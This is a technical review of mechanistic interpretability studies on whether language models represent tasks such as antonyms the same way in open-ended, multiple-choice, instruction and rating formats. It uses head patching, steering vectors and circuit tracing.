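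The overlap table compares two scores but doesn't show whether the causal heads change with the format. To find out, the researchers ranked the heads of Llama 3.1 70B by indirect effect in each format. Three heads were in the top ten for all three formats. Six were in the top ten only for multiple choice, and one was in the top ten for multiple choice and one other format. A study that used only open-ended prompts would miss most of the heads with the largest effects in multiple choice.

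The six heads might do work such as comparing options or finding a letter, like the select-and-copy heads of Tulchinskii and colleagues, but the experiment did not test this. In multiple-choice prompts, the outputs of the six group less clearly by concept than those of the three shared heads, as expected if the six mainly handle the options.

One result from the 2025 study seems to contradict this split but is compatible with it. Opiełka and colleagues ranked heads by their effects on English open-ended antonyms, then by their average effects on English, French and multiple-choice antonyms. The top 100 heads overlapped by 89%. However, the second average includes the first, and if effects are small in multiple choice, adding them barely changes the ranking. The overlap therefore shows that adding formats to the average brings few new heads into the top 100, but not that multiple choice alone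 would select the same ones.

### Patching from one format into another

The three shared heads matter in both formats, but they add very different vectors to the residual stream in each. Opiełka and colleagues found that the heads' outputs grouped prompts by concept within multiple choice, but were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts for the same concept.

Cross-format patching copies each head's mean output on clean prompts in one format into corrupted prompts in a different format, to test whether the output still helps there. The table gives the largest average indirect effect of any head in Llama 3.1 70B. The last two columns show how many of the top five heads also belong to the standard function vector or concept vector.

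| Copied from | Copied into | Largest effect | Function-vector heads | Concept-vector heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English open-ended | French open-ended | 0.22 | 4 | 0 |
| French open-ended | English open-ended | 0.41 | 4 | 0 |
| Multiple choice | English open-ended | 0.23 | 3 | 0 |
| Multiple choice | French open-ended | 0.12 | 4 | 0 |
| English open-ended | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 | 0 |
| French open-ended | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |

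Head 18 in layer 31 was in the top five in every case, including patching within a format. So some heads remain causal when the format changes, though their outputs change, and others become important only in multiple choice.

The table is also evidence that the outputs have something in common across formats. Copying one head's mean output from multiple choice into an English open-ended prompt raised the probability of the right word by 23 percentage points. The model could evidently use something in that output, even though it is nearly orthogonal to the head's usual open-ended output. But the model may not have used the concept itself. In a corrupted prompt, the head may be promoting a wrong answer, in which case overwriting its output with almost anything would help. Patching in the head's mean output for a different concept, such as plurals into an antonym prompt, would test this.

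In the other direction, the effects almost disappear. An increase of 0.01 or 0.02 is too small for the ranking of the top five heads to mean much, even though they share more heads with the function vector (one or two) than chance would predict. The researchers take the table as confirmation that function-vector heads drive the answer in every format. The table supports this well for open-ended targets but only weakly for multiple-choice ones.

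The small effects have at least three possible explanations, which the experiment can't distinguish. First, the open-ended output may lack something that the multiple-choice task needs. Second, the patch may come too late. It changes only the last token, and the model may already have compared the options with the query by then. Sun and colleagues found that information about which option to choose is present at the option tokens before the decision head reads it. Third, the corrupted prompt may do too little damage. If the model still tends to choose the right letter without useful examples, patching has little to restore.

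### A shared concept can hide behind a format offset

Opiełka and colleagues argue that if the shared heads represented the concept the same way in both formats, the cosine similarities should show a common direction. Since the outputs are nearly orthogonal, they conclude that these heads encode something like "antonym in multiple-choice format". They allow that the heads could hold both kinds of information, but not in a form that a linear method could read across formats.

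This inference is too strong, as some simple arithmetic shows. Suppose that each function vector is the sum of a format part f and a concept part c, at right angles to each other. Let the format part have a squared length of 9 and the concept part a squared length of 1. Also suppose that the format parts for open-ended and multiple choice are orthogonal, as are the parts for different concepts. Each whole vector then has a squared length of 10, so the cosine similarities are

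$$\cos(\text{same format, different concept}) = \frac{9}{10} = 0.9$$

$$\cos(\text{same concept, different format}) = \frac{1}{10} = 0.1$$

These numbers closely resemble the reported pattern, yet the concept part is identical in both formats, so a probe along c would work in either. The low similarity shows only that most of the vector's length comes from the part that depends on the format.

To check for a hidden concept part, a researcher could subtract each format's mean vector before computing the similarities. In this example, the similarity between vectors for the same concept would rise from 0.1 to 1. If the heads encoded the concept differently in each format, the similarity would stay low. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) uses a similar subtraction, building function vectors from each head's deviation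 from its average output over a general corpus. That removes what a head outputs on ordinary text, but a test of format would need a separate average for each format.

A second way to avoid the problem is to compare patterns of similarity instead of the vectors themselves. This means computing one matrix of similarities among the multiple-choice prompts and another among the open-ended prompts, then correlating the two. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka et al., 2026), a follow-up study with some of the same authors, measured this for 73 concept heads in Llama 3.1 70B and found an average correlation of 0.40. The same measurement on function-vector heads would show whether they too preserve the relations between concepts when the format changes.

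### Multiple-choice items that need no antonyms

The wrong options in Opiełka and colleagues' prompts are random, so "flat" is the only option for "spherical" that is related to shape. A model that always picks the word most closely associated with the query would answer correctly without using the antonym relation in the examples. The same strategy works for synonyms, plurals and most of the other concepts.

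Language models do take this kind of shortcut. Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?*, gave eight models Dutch analogies from a children's learning platform, such as "horse belongs to stable like chicken belongs to ?". When they removed the first pair, leaving only the third word, the models still solved most items. The platform's answer options are all associated with the third word, so choosing by association should work even better when the wrong options are random.

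If the models solve the multiple-choice prompts by choosing the related word, several of the findings have a simpler explanation. Function vectors would be similar for all concepts in multiple choice because the model does the same thing each time. They would differ from the open-ended vectors because relatedness alone can't determine the answer to an open-ended prompt. For example, "round" and "flat" are equally related to "spherical". Patching into multiple choice would have little effect because the model needs no examples to find the related word. The difference between the formats would still be real, but it would reflect two different tasks rather than two representations of one concept.

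There is some evidence against this argument about the design. The shared heads group multiple-choice prompts by concept, so information about the concept does reach the last token, even if the model doesn't need it. But the heads could be grouping prompts by the kind of word they contain, because each concept has its own list of words, with verbs in the past-tense prompts and nouns in the plural prompts. A head that responded only to the kind of word would score well at grouping by concept in any format or language, though it would have more trouble with antonyms and synonyms, which often use the same kinds of word.

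Reusing the same words under different relations would fix both problems. The options for "spherical" could be "flat", "round", "sphere" and "ball", with examples that call for an antonym in one prompt and a synonym in another. The model would then have to use the relation to choose, and the vocabulary would no longer indicate the concept.

### Choosing heads by the property they are meant to show

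Concept heads are the heads whose outputs group most strongly by concept across formats, so concept vectors are expected to group by concept more strongly than function vectors do. Opiełka and colleagues report no separate set of prompts for this comparison, so they used the same prompts to select the heads and to show their invariance. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009) calls this "double dipping" and warns that it distorts results when the measurements are noisy.

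The main question is whether the invariance extends to concepts and formats that weren't used to select the heads. Choosing heads on the two open-ended formats and then testing them on multiple choice would check this for formats, and leaving out one concept at a time would check it for concepts. Noise is probably a smaller concern. Each head's score uses more than half a million pairs of prompts, and even the largest model has only 5,120 heads, so a head is unlikely to reach the top by luck.

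Selection alone can't produce invariance where there is none. In the 2025 study, Opiełka and colleagues applied the same procedure to "previous" and "next", using both familiar lists, such as the days of the week, and sequences of arbitrary words or letters. No head scored above 0.16, whereas the maximum for the verbal concepts was 0.75 out of a possible 0.82 or so. Llama 3.1 70B was still 98% accurate on the familiar lists. The method can therefore fail to find concept heads, which makes its success with antonyms and categories more informative.

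This problem doesn't affect the near-orthogonality of the function vectors. Their heads were chosen for having the largest effects on the answer, a criterion that doesn't favour heads whose outputs change with the format.

### Whether concept heads affect the answer

On their conference poster, Opiełka and colleagues conclude that "abstract representations are mechanistically separate from causal representations". Their 2025 study had given a similar impression. In it, they found that concept vectors often represented the right concept on the 132 of 300 open-ended prompts that Llama answered wrongly. They acknowledge that some of those answers may have been reasonable, since a word can have more than one antonym.

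The evidence that concept heads have no causal role comes mainly from patching one head at a time, which tests whether a single head is enough to restore a task that the prompt no longer demonstrates. Concept heads don't restore the task individually, but they could still contribute as a group or when the prompt already makes the task clear. Adding concept vectors to the residual stream pushes the model towards the concept when the prompt contains examples of it. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that concept heads might detect the concept and pass it on to the function-vector heads, or that they might belong to a backup mechanism that normally makes little difference.

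Pinier and colleagues tested whether the heads are necessary by removing them. They mainly compared attention heads with recordings of human brain activity, but they also scored heads in much the same two ways as before. The task was to complete patterns such as AAABAAA (the answer is B), with words or symbols in place of the letters. Both formats end with "Answer:" and ask for the same word, and the multiple-choice version only adds a list of four options, so the contrast is much cleaner than in the earlier studies.

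Across 17 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, setting the outputs of function-vector heads to zero lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than doing the same to random heads. This gap changed as more heads were zeroed, and it peaked at 12.5% of all heads. For concept heads, the gap peaked at 20.7 points, with 19.5% of all heads zeroed. Removing either kind of head lowered accuracy more than removing random heads in all 17 models.

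The researchers ranked the function-vector heads on open-ended prompts but measured the damage on multiple-choice prompts. The large loss of 20.7 points is therefore better evidence than the tiny patching effects that the two formats share causal heads, at least for this task and at this scale. It is also evidence against a complete separation between representing a concept and producing an answer. However, 19.5% of the heads in a 70-billion-parameter Llama is about 1,000 heads, and the concept vector for that model used five, so the result is little evidence about those five. Pinier and colleagues caution that their concept score "does not prove format invariance or causal use".

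Location may also explain part of the loss. The random heads came from all layers, while the top concept heads in Llama 3.1 70B lie in layers 22 to 39 out of 80. Another result in the same study shows that location can matter. Removing the 800 heads that best matched a "novelty" profile (attending to the odd symbol out) lowered accuracy by only 8 points, while removing 130 such heads, chosen mostly from layers 16 to 35, lowered it by 15. A comparison with random heads from the same layers would show how much of the 20.7-point loss comes from removing the concept heads in particular.

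## Using a vector taken from another format

Function vectors for the same concept are nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, but a vector from one format might still work in the other, because vectors that point in different directions can have the same effect on a model. To test this, researchers extract a vector from prompts in one format, add it to the residual stream while the model processes a prompt in another, and check whether the answer changes as intended.

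### Prompts that mix two concepts

Opiełka and colleagues ran this test on prompts that contain two concepts. Each prompt gives three examples of one concept, such as antonyms, then two examples of English-to-French translation, and then a query word. Without steering, the models tend to continue translating. The researchers tried to make them apply the first concept instead by adding a vector for it at the last token.

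Each vector is the sum of the selected heads' average outputs over 50 prompts in a single format. The mixed prompts are open-ended and their antonyms are in English, so only the vectors built from English open-ended prompts match their format.

For one query, "salty", Llama 3.1 70B initially gave a probability of 49% to "sa", the start of the French "salé", and 2% to "sweet". The table shows the tokens whose probability each vector raised most, in percentage points.

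| Vector taken from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English open-ended | sweet +56, fresh +16, bland +6 | sweet +49, fresh +8, bland +3 |
| French open-ended | su +31, dou +27, frais +5 | sweet +54, fresh +9, bland +3 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53, A +1 | sweet +35, fresh +12, bland +4 |

The French function vector carries the antonym relation, since "su" and "dou" are presumably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", two French words for "sweet". It also carries some information about language. The researchers measured success by the probability of the English answer, so a vector that produces good French antonyms counts as a failure.

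The multiple-choice function vector makes the model produce an opening bracket, even though the vector comes from prompts that already end with a bracket and are followed by a letter. The mixed prompts end with "A:", where an answer in the style of "(b)" would begin with a bracket. The vector may therefore act like an instruction to answer in multiple-choice style, with the later layers producing the token that fits the position. "Sweet" became hardly more likely, but the vector could still affect which word follows the bracket, since only the first token was measured.

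"Salty" is a favourable example because the researchers also used antonym prompts to choose the steering strength and the number of heads. Across all the concepts and models, function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched, but they often lost it when the formats differed, especially if the vectors came from multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors had smaller effects, but these persisted more often when the format changed.

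Opiełka and colleagues also compared the whole distribution over next tokens after steering with a matching and a non-matching vector. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions p and q are identical and grows as they differ:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Here p is the distribution after steering with the non-matching vector, and q is the distribution after steering with the matching vector. The divergence was lower for concept vectors in all four models, and their advantage was larger for multiple choice than for French. However, this measure favours weak vectors, because two vectors with no effect would have a divergence of zero. Some of the concept vectors' advantage therefore comes from their smaller effects. Smaller effects can't explain the "salty" example, where the concept vectors had large effects and still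 agreed.

### What a concept vector adds

Concept vectors have almost no effect when the prompt contains no examples. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors can start a task, while concept vectors can only strengthen one that the prompt has already introduced.

This makes the successful transfers harder to interpret. The mixed prompts offer only two concepts, antonym and translation, so anything that discourages translation will favor the antonym. A vector that encoded only "answer in English" would make "sweet" more likely without encoding the antonym relation.

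A second experiment counts against that explanation. The researchers wrote prompts that mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translations, then added concept vectors taken from English prompts. The vectors raised the probability of the Spanish antonym, such as "muerto" for "vivo", but not that of the English translation or an English antonym. An "answer in English" signal would have favoured the translation. But a general signal against translating could still produce both results. Adding the concept vector for plurals to an antonym prompt would test this, since it should help much less than the antonym vector if the vectors carry the concept.

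The French function vectors are also less specific to French than they look. In the two larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of the French translation almost as much as those from French prompts did. The vectors seem to carry a general signal for a foreign language, and the prompt determines which language.

Two features of the design limit what these results show about multiple choice. First, Opiełka and colleagues chose the concept heads partly by the heads' responses to multiple-choice prompts, so multiple choice was not a held-out format. Second, all the mixed prompts are open-ended, so the experiment tests whether a multiple-choice vector works in an open-ended prompt but not the reverse, where the same researchers' patching effects almost disappeared.

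### Eight templates for the same task

In a much larger study, *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) kept the prompts open-ended and changed only their wording. The study covered 12 tasks in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each task had eight templates, such as "The opposite of X is", "antonym(X) =" and "What is the antonym of X?". Nadaf took a vector from each template and tested it on the other seven, which gives 56 ordered pairs per task in each model and 4,032 in total.

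Each of Nadaf's vectors is the mean residual stream at the last token of 15 prompts with worked examples, minus the mean for the same 15 queries without examples. Unlike Todd and colleagues' function vectors, they don't involve selecting attention heads. Nadaf tried many layers and strengths and reported the best accuracy, so the absolute numbers are somewhat optimistic. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

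| Task | No vector | Vector from the same template | Vector from another template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 46 | 73.8 | 74.4 |
| Synonyms | 20 | 35.7 | 31.6 |
| Capital cities | 8 | 66.5 | 63.2 |
| English to Spanish | 56 | 83.3 | 65.6 |
| Past tense | 50 | 89.2 | 79.3 |
| Plurals | 45 | 84.5 | 88.7 |

On the tasks where steering worked, changing the template lowered performance by an average of only 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model. Transferring a vector between styles, for example from a question to the function-like notation, was no harder than transferring it between two templates of the same style.

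Vectors that worked better on their own template also tended to work better on other templates, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.93. For antonyms in Llama 3.1 8B, a vector from "Given the word X, the antonym is" reached 92% accuracy on its own template, while one from "X has the opposite meaning of" reached 10%. A researcher who chose the second template might blame poor transfer on the change of format, when the vector rarely worked even on its own template.

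Cosine similarity barely predicted transfer accuracy, with correlations between −0.20 and +0.13 across the six models. The task alone explained 40% to 59% of the variance in accuracy, and adding cosine similarity explained at most another 1.1%. Nadaf had earlier found a correlation of −0.57 in a study of only three tasks, but it disappeared in the larger sample.

Part of the reason is that cosine similarity is symmetric, while transfer depends on which vector is the source. The cosine similarity between the strong and weak antonym vectors is the same in both directions, but only the strong one is likely to transfer.

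*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for a different behaviour, whether a model's written reasoning acknowledges a hint in the prompt. In Gemma 3 12B, a vector from one dataset worked on other datasets even though it was not aligned with their vectors. In Qwen 3.5 9B, the vectors were moderately aligned but had no effect. The outcome depended mainly on where the researchers applied a vector, and much less on where it came from.

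### Templates that already name the task

Nadaf interprets the successful transfer as evidence that a vector carries an abstract instruction, independent of style. The vectors don't seem to work by promoting particular answers. When Nadaf converted them directly into token scores, on average at most about 4% of the top 50 tokens were correct outputs for the task, even though some of the vectors gave over 90% accuracy.

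The instruction may be very general, though. Nearly all the templates name the task, so the vector doesn't have to specify it. Llama 3.1 8B can name many capital cities, since it answered 84% of these questions correctly after five examples. It scored 8% without examples or a vector, probably because it continued "The capital of France is" with something other than the name of a city. A vector that meant "give the answer now, in one word" would fix this in any template. Testing the plurals vector on capital cities would show how much of the improvement is specific to the task.

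The study shows that these vectors still work when open-ended prompts are reworded, but it provides no evidence about multiple choice because none of the templates lists answer options. Larger changes in what the model has to write can reduce transfer even without a list of options. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes writing-style vectors whose effects changed substantially when the researchers moved from the prompts used for extraction to summaries and emails. Vectors for second-person narration and the use of headers transferred poorly in both models, while the effect of a "tweet style" vector increased.

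### Instructions and examples

A prompt can also specify a task by describing it or by giving examples. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared the instruction "Map a country to its capital city" with a list of countries and their capitals, and did the same for about 50 tasks. Both kinds of prompt end with the same query and colon, and the correct answer to both is the same word. This avoids two of the problems with comparing multiple-choice and open-ended prompts, which differ in their last token and in the kind of answer they require.

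The researchers ranked attention heads by their indirect effects for each kind of prompt. The two top-20 lists shared seven heads in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models and four in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models, while two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average. Function-vector and concept-vector heads also mostly differ but overlap far more than chance would predict.

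Some of the difference may come from how the researchers corrupted the prompts. When a prompt contained examples, they shuffled the answers, so the corrupted prompt still showed a list of questions and answers. When it contained instructions, they replaced them with random tokens, passages from Wikipedia or instructions for another task. A head that helps the model ignore misleading examples would score well only when the answers were shuffled.

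Function vectors taken from instructions and from examples both worked, but each type worked less well in the other's setting. Vectors from instructions raised accuracy on prompts without examples from below 20% to above 50% in the best models, but did badly when the prompt contained shuffled examples. Vectors from examples also lost accuracy outside their own setting, but they lost less.

Davidson and colleagues then added both vectors at once, which worked better than either vector alone in three of their four main models. This suggests that the two vectors carry different information. But adding the same vector twice did about as well in some cases, so part of the benefit came from a stronger intervention.

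Davidson and colleagues also combined the heads found with one kind of prompt and the activations from the other. Accuracy was always lower than with the ordinary vectors, but it usually fell less for heads found with instructions. They conclude that these heads are more useful for examples than heads found with examples are for instructions. The heads' individual effects support this only in absolute terms. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, heads found with instructions had an average effect of 0.37 percentage points on prompts with examples, compared with 0.19 points the other way round. However, the top heads for examples have larger effects to begin with. As a share of the effect of each prompt type's own top heads, the figures are 25% and 28%, and in the other three models the share is clearly larger for heads found with examples. The individual effects therefore don't explain the difference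 in accuracy.

### Heads that output the name of the task

The model may have a common representation of the task even though the heads differ. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that failing to find one with their method does not prove that none exists, and a study using a different method found one.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for heads whose outputs describe the task when converted into tokens. On antonym prompts, some heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct output "opposite" and "reverse". A head counts as a "lexical task head" if a suitable word is among its top ten tokens on at least 10% of prompts. This threshold is lenient, but 73% of these heads were the same whether the prompt gave instructions or examples, while unrelated tasks often used different ones.

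Patching provides stronger evidence. Yang, Li and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over prompts of one kind, scaled them up and copied them into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Outputs from instruction prompts and from example prompts improved accuracy by similar amounts. Outputs from a related task, naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect. This control shows that the heads supply information about the particular task as well as a general push to answer.

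The effect ranged from about 10% to 90% of task performance across 17 tasks. The lexical task heads also differ from the heads that make up function vectors. So two studies of the same contrast reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether a model has a common representation of a task. One ranked heads by their effect on the answer, and the other ranked them by the words they output. An easy next test would be to check whether the same heads output "opposite" when an antonym question comes with lettered options.

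### A shared shift across 1,036 concept pairs

The studies above use a few dozen tasks at most. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception or comforting and tormenting. For each pair, two language models wrote 2,000 matched stories, half expressing each side. The researchers averaged the activations over the words of each story, then subtracted one side's mean from the other's.

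The same stories were presented in five ways, including as plain text, as a user's message and as an assistant's reply. In Qwen3 8B, the vectors for the same pair in two presentations had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. Results were similar in the other two model families, although some of these comparisons also switched between a base model and its instruction-tuned version.

The small remaining differences had a pattern. The ten most important directions accounted for 71% to 75% of the total squared movement, compared with the 0.2% to 0.3% expected if each concept had moved in its own random direction. Each concept also tended to move in similar directions under different changes of presentation. Scherbakov and colleagues describe this as a single shared shift, but the percentages are for ten directions combined, and they don't show that every concept moved by the same amount.

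The vectors that moved most were for concepts about how a response is written or reasoned out, such as verbosity or working backwards from a goal. Vectors for concepts about emotion and harm moved least. In Qwen3 8B, the agreement score was 0.933 for verbosity and 0.982 for comforting and tormenting. These scores correspond to angles of roughly 21 and 11 degrees, so even the stable vectors moved about half as far as the sensitive ones.

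Scherbakov and colleagues suggest that a new presentation changes the text's register, and that the directions encoding register rotate as a result. But the pair formality and casualness, a clear example of register, was among the six most stable. The explanation may be right for some concepts, but it doesn't fit all of them.

This study also shows that vectors can differ in direction and work equally well. Vectors from one model's stories had a median cosine of only about 0.87 with vectors from the other's. They still separated the two sides almost perfectly, with a median area under the ROC curve of at least 0.993, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

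### Why some vectors keep the format and others lose it

Two differences between the studies may explain why one found cosines of 0.92 to 0.97 while Opiełka and colleagues found values near zero. Changing how a story is presented is a much smaller change than adding answer options, because the story tokens stay the same and the model doesn't have to answer anything. The two studies also construct their vectors differently.

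Scherbakov and colleagues take the difference between the means of two sets of stories presented in the same way, so any format component common to both cancels out. Opiełka and colleagues compute their function vectors without subtraction, so those vectors keep the format component in full. Nadaf subtracts prompts without examples, which removes what the template contributes on its own but keeps whatever the presence of examples adds.

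Scherbakov and colleagues therefore measured the shift that remains after any constant effect of format cancels out. This shift shows that format also slightly changes the difference between the two sides of a concept. Subtracting one fixed vector from every activation would not correct that change.

### Separate representations or a removable offset

The evidence on transfer has two broad interpretations. A model might represent "antonym" separately in each format, so that a vector taken from one format would be useless in the other. Or it might use the same representation in both and add an offset for the format, which a researcher could remove.

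Opiełka and colleagues lean towards the first interpretation for function vectors and propose treating them as dependent on both task and format. The bracket in the "salty" example fits this interpretation, as do the different heads and mismatched vectors in Davidson and colleagues' study. The very small effects of patching from open-ended into multiple-choice prompts also fit, but they have other possible explanations.

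Other results are easier to explain with a shared representation. The French function vector produced antonyms in French, as a concept plus a language offset should. The concept vector from multiple choice raised "sweet" by 35 points, about 70% as much as the matching vector did. Patching a single head's output from multiple choice into an open-ended prompt also helped, and Yang, Li and colleagues could swap outputs between instructions and examples with little loss. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to treat low cosines as strong evidence against a shared representation. In Llama 3 8B, patching about 70 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions restored 78.8% of the accuracy lost to corrupted examples, while patching all the others restored none. Most of a vector could therefore change with the format without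 affecting the part that specifies the task.

The evidence favours a shared representation with an offset for changes of wording, language or presentation, but it is much less settled for multiple choice. Both interpretations could also be partly right, with some heads carrying the concept in every format and others working only when there are options to choose from.

The existing data would allow a more direct test. A researcher could average the multiple-choice function vectors over all seven concepts, subtract this average from the antonym vector and add the result to the "salty" prompt. If the formats differ by a removable offset, the bracket should lose its advantage and "sweet" should become more likely. If they use separate representations, the bracket should still become less likely, but no antonym should replace it. The second result would be ambiguous with the existing prompts,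 because their wrong options are random and the model may be able to answer without using the antonym relation. The vectors would need to come from prompts with harder options.

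## Tracing circuits under different answer formats

Transferring a vector tests one piece of a model's computation. Circuit tracing maps many pieces and the connections between them, so researchers can use it to check whether a new format changes the whole computation or only the last stage, where the model turns an answer into a particular token.

### Edge attribution

Circuit tracing treats a transformer as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads and feed-forward blocks. An edge runs from one node (the sender) to a later node (the receiver) that reads the sender's output from the residual stream. Patching the edges one at a time would take far too long, since Gemma 3 12B has about 1.46 million candidate edges on a single grammar task. Edge attribution instead uses gradients to estimate the effects of all the edges at once.

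In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) used this method to study models that act as judges, for example by rating a text or another model's answer. For ratings from 1 to 5, the method works as follows.

1. The researchers write pairs of prompts with the same wording but opposite content, such as a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence. One is the clean prompt and the other the corrupted prompt. They run the model on both and store every part's output.
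2. They summarise the model's answer as an expected rating, $\mathrm{EV} = \sum_r r \cdot P(r)$, which weights each rating r by its probability.
3. On the corrupted prompt, they calculate how strongly the expected rating responds to a small change in each receiver's input. One backward pass through the network gives all these gradients.
4. For each edge, they multiply the receiver's gradient by the difference between the sender's outputs on the two prompts.
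5. They combine the scores over all the pairs and keep the highest-ranking edges, usually 200.

The score in step 4, for an edge from sender S to receiver R, is

$$\mathrm{score}(S \to R) = m \,\big(S^{\mathrm{clean}} - S^{\mathrm{corr}}\big) \cdot \nabla_R\,\mathrm{EV}$$

where m is +1 if the clean prompt gets the higher rating and −1 if it gets the lower one, so that opposite pairs don't cancel out. Suppose m is +1, the sender's output differs by (0.2, −0.1) and the gradient is (3, 1). The score is then 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, so restoring this one connection should raise the expected rating by about half a point. For a connection between two token positions, the researchers also multiply by the attention weight between them.

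The score is a straight-line approximation, which can be wrong when an edge's effect isn't proportional to the change in its input. Feldhus and colleagues therefore checked each circuit by starting from the corrupted run and restoring only the top k edges, the circuit $C_k$:

$$\mathrm{faithfulness} = \frac{\mathrm{EV}(C_k) - \mathrm{EV}_{\mathrm{corr}}}{\mathrm{EV}_{\mathrm{clean}} - \mathrm{EV}_{\mathrm{corr}}}$$

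If the two prompts have expected ratings of 4.5 and 1.5 and the restored run reaches 4.2, the faithfulness is 0.9, because the run recovers 2.7 points of the 3-point gap. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, 200 or fewer edges recovered nearly all of the gap.

Edge attribution tends to miss parts of the model that handle the format the same way regardless of content, as does activation patching between prompts of the same format.

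### A rating and a verdict on the same items

Feldhus and colleagues traced circuits in five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters on five tasks: grammar, inference (whether one sentence follows from another), sentence similarity, the sentiment of reviews, and the quality of a model's response. They posed each task in two answer formats. For grammar, for example, they asked the model either to rate a sentence's acceptability from 1 to 5 or to judge whether it was acceptable. Neither format lists lettered options, so the study doesn't directly compare multiple-choice with open-ended prompts.

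Feldhus and colleagues open with two sentences that both describe a boy jumping into a lake. Gemma 3 12B rated their similarity 3 out of 5 but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The researchers treat this as an inconsistency, although a middling rating and a "No" don't strictly contradict each other.

They call the parts found in both circuits the latent evaluator, and the parts found in only one circuit task formatters. On the grammar task in Gemma 3 12B, the two circuits together contained 17 attention heads: 3 in both, 9 only in the rating circuit and 5 only in the verdict circuit. They hypothesize that the latent evaluator computes a judgment, which the formatters then convert into a number or a word.

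The positions of these heads don't fit the hypothesis very well. The three shared heads are in the last three of the model's 48 layers, while seven of the nine rating-only heads are in layers 16 to 26. The shared heads mostly carry information from the end of the question to the answer position, which seems closer to producing an answer than to evaluating a sentence. The shared feed-forward blocks fit better, since many are in the middle layers. But in the rating circuit, some blocks from layer 25 onwards already signal that the next token will be a number, so preparation for the format starts about halfway through the model.

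Whether a head appears specific to one format also depends on the task. On sentence similarity, the circuits in the same model contained 25 heads, 10 of them shared across formats. Four of those 10 had appeared only in the rating circuit on the grammar task.

Comparing the circuits layer by layer gives better evidence that the two formats' circuits diverge in the late layers. In the middle layers, the similarity-rating circuit overlapped about as much with the similarity-verdict circuit as with rating circuits for other tasks. In the final layers, it overlapped less with the verdict circuit than with any of those rating circuits, even though the verdict circuit was for the same task.

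### Removing the shared part

Feldhus and colleagues next tested whether the latent evaluator is specific to judging. They set the outputs of its heads and feed-forward blocks to zero, measured the model's accuracy on knowledge tests, and compared the results with those from removing an equal number of random heads and blocks. In Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy on the clinical-knowledge part of MMLU fell from 78% to 48% without the latent evaluator and to 20% without the random parts. In Gemma 3 12B, the pattern was reversed, and accuracy fell from 79% to 18% without the latent evaluator and to 56% without the random parts. In the other three models, removing the latent evaluator lowered accuracy less than removing random parts on every test but one.

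They conclude that judging is largely separate from knowledge in four of the five models. However, they chose the random parts from the whole network, including early layers whose removal might hurt performance on any task, whereas the latent evaluator is concentrated in the middle and late layers. Pinier and colleagues' comparison of concept heads with random heads had the same problem. In Qwen2.5 14B, where the researchers removed only two feed-forward blocks at a time, accuracy varied widely depending on which random blocks they removed, averaging 63% with a standard deviation of 31 points over three trials.

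The evidence that judgment collapses without the latent evaluator comes from a different intervention. The researchers replaced the signals on the evaluator's edges, one edge after another, with signals from the corrupted prompt, which has the opposite correct rating. This shows that the edges matter for the rating, but the damage to judgment isn't directly comparable with the damage to knowledge.

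The results for the three shared heads in Gemma 3 12B may reflect answer format more than knowledge. Removing these heads lowered accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points on three parts of MMLU, while removing three random heads had almost no effect. But removing the shared heads barely affected results on two tests with yes/no or true/false answers, or on a test in which the model completes a factual statement without seeing any options. Feldhus and colleagues suggest that the heads help verify candidate answers. Since MMLU is multiple-choice, the heads might also help the model choose between several options. Asking the MMLU questions without options would help separate these explanations.

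### Format transfer injection

The researchers used a method they call format transfer injection to test whether the latent evaluator carries a judgment that both formats can use. They stored the latent evaluator's activations while the model rated a good item, such as a grammatical sentence. They then ran the model on a verdict prompt about a bad item and replaced the evaluator's activations with the stored ones. If both formats can use the judgment, the answer should flip from "No" to "Yes".

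The table shows the percentage of answers that flipped. Asterisks mark results from 26 pairs or fewer.

| Task | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 100.0* | 91.7* | 25.0* | 14.9 | 0.0 |
| Inference | 99.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Similarity | 100.0 | 5.1 | – | 50.0 | 96.8 |
| Reviews | 66.4 | 31.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Response quality | 100.0 | 41.2 | 22.2* | 7.7* | 5.3* |

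More than half of the answers flipped in 7 of the 24 combinations, and 5 of those were in Qwen2.5 7B. When the injection worked, the model answered with "Yes" or "Entailment" and never with "5". So the activations changed the verdict without making the model answer in the rating format.

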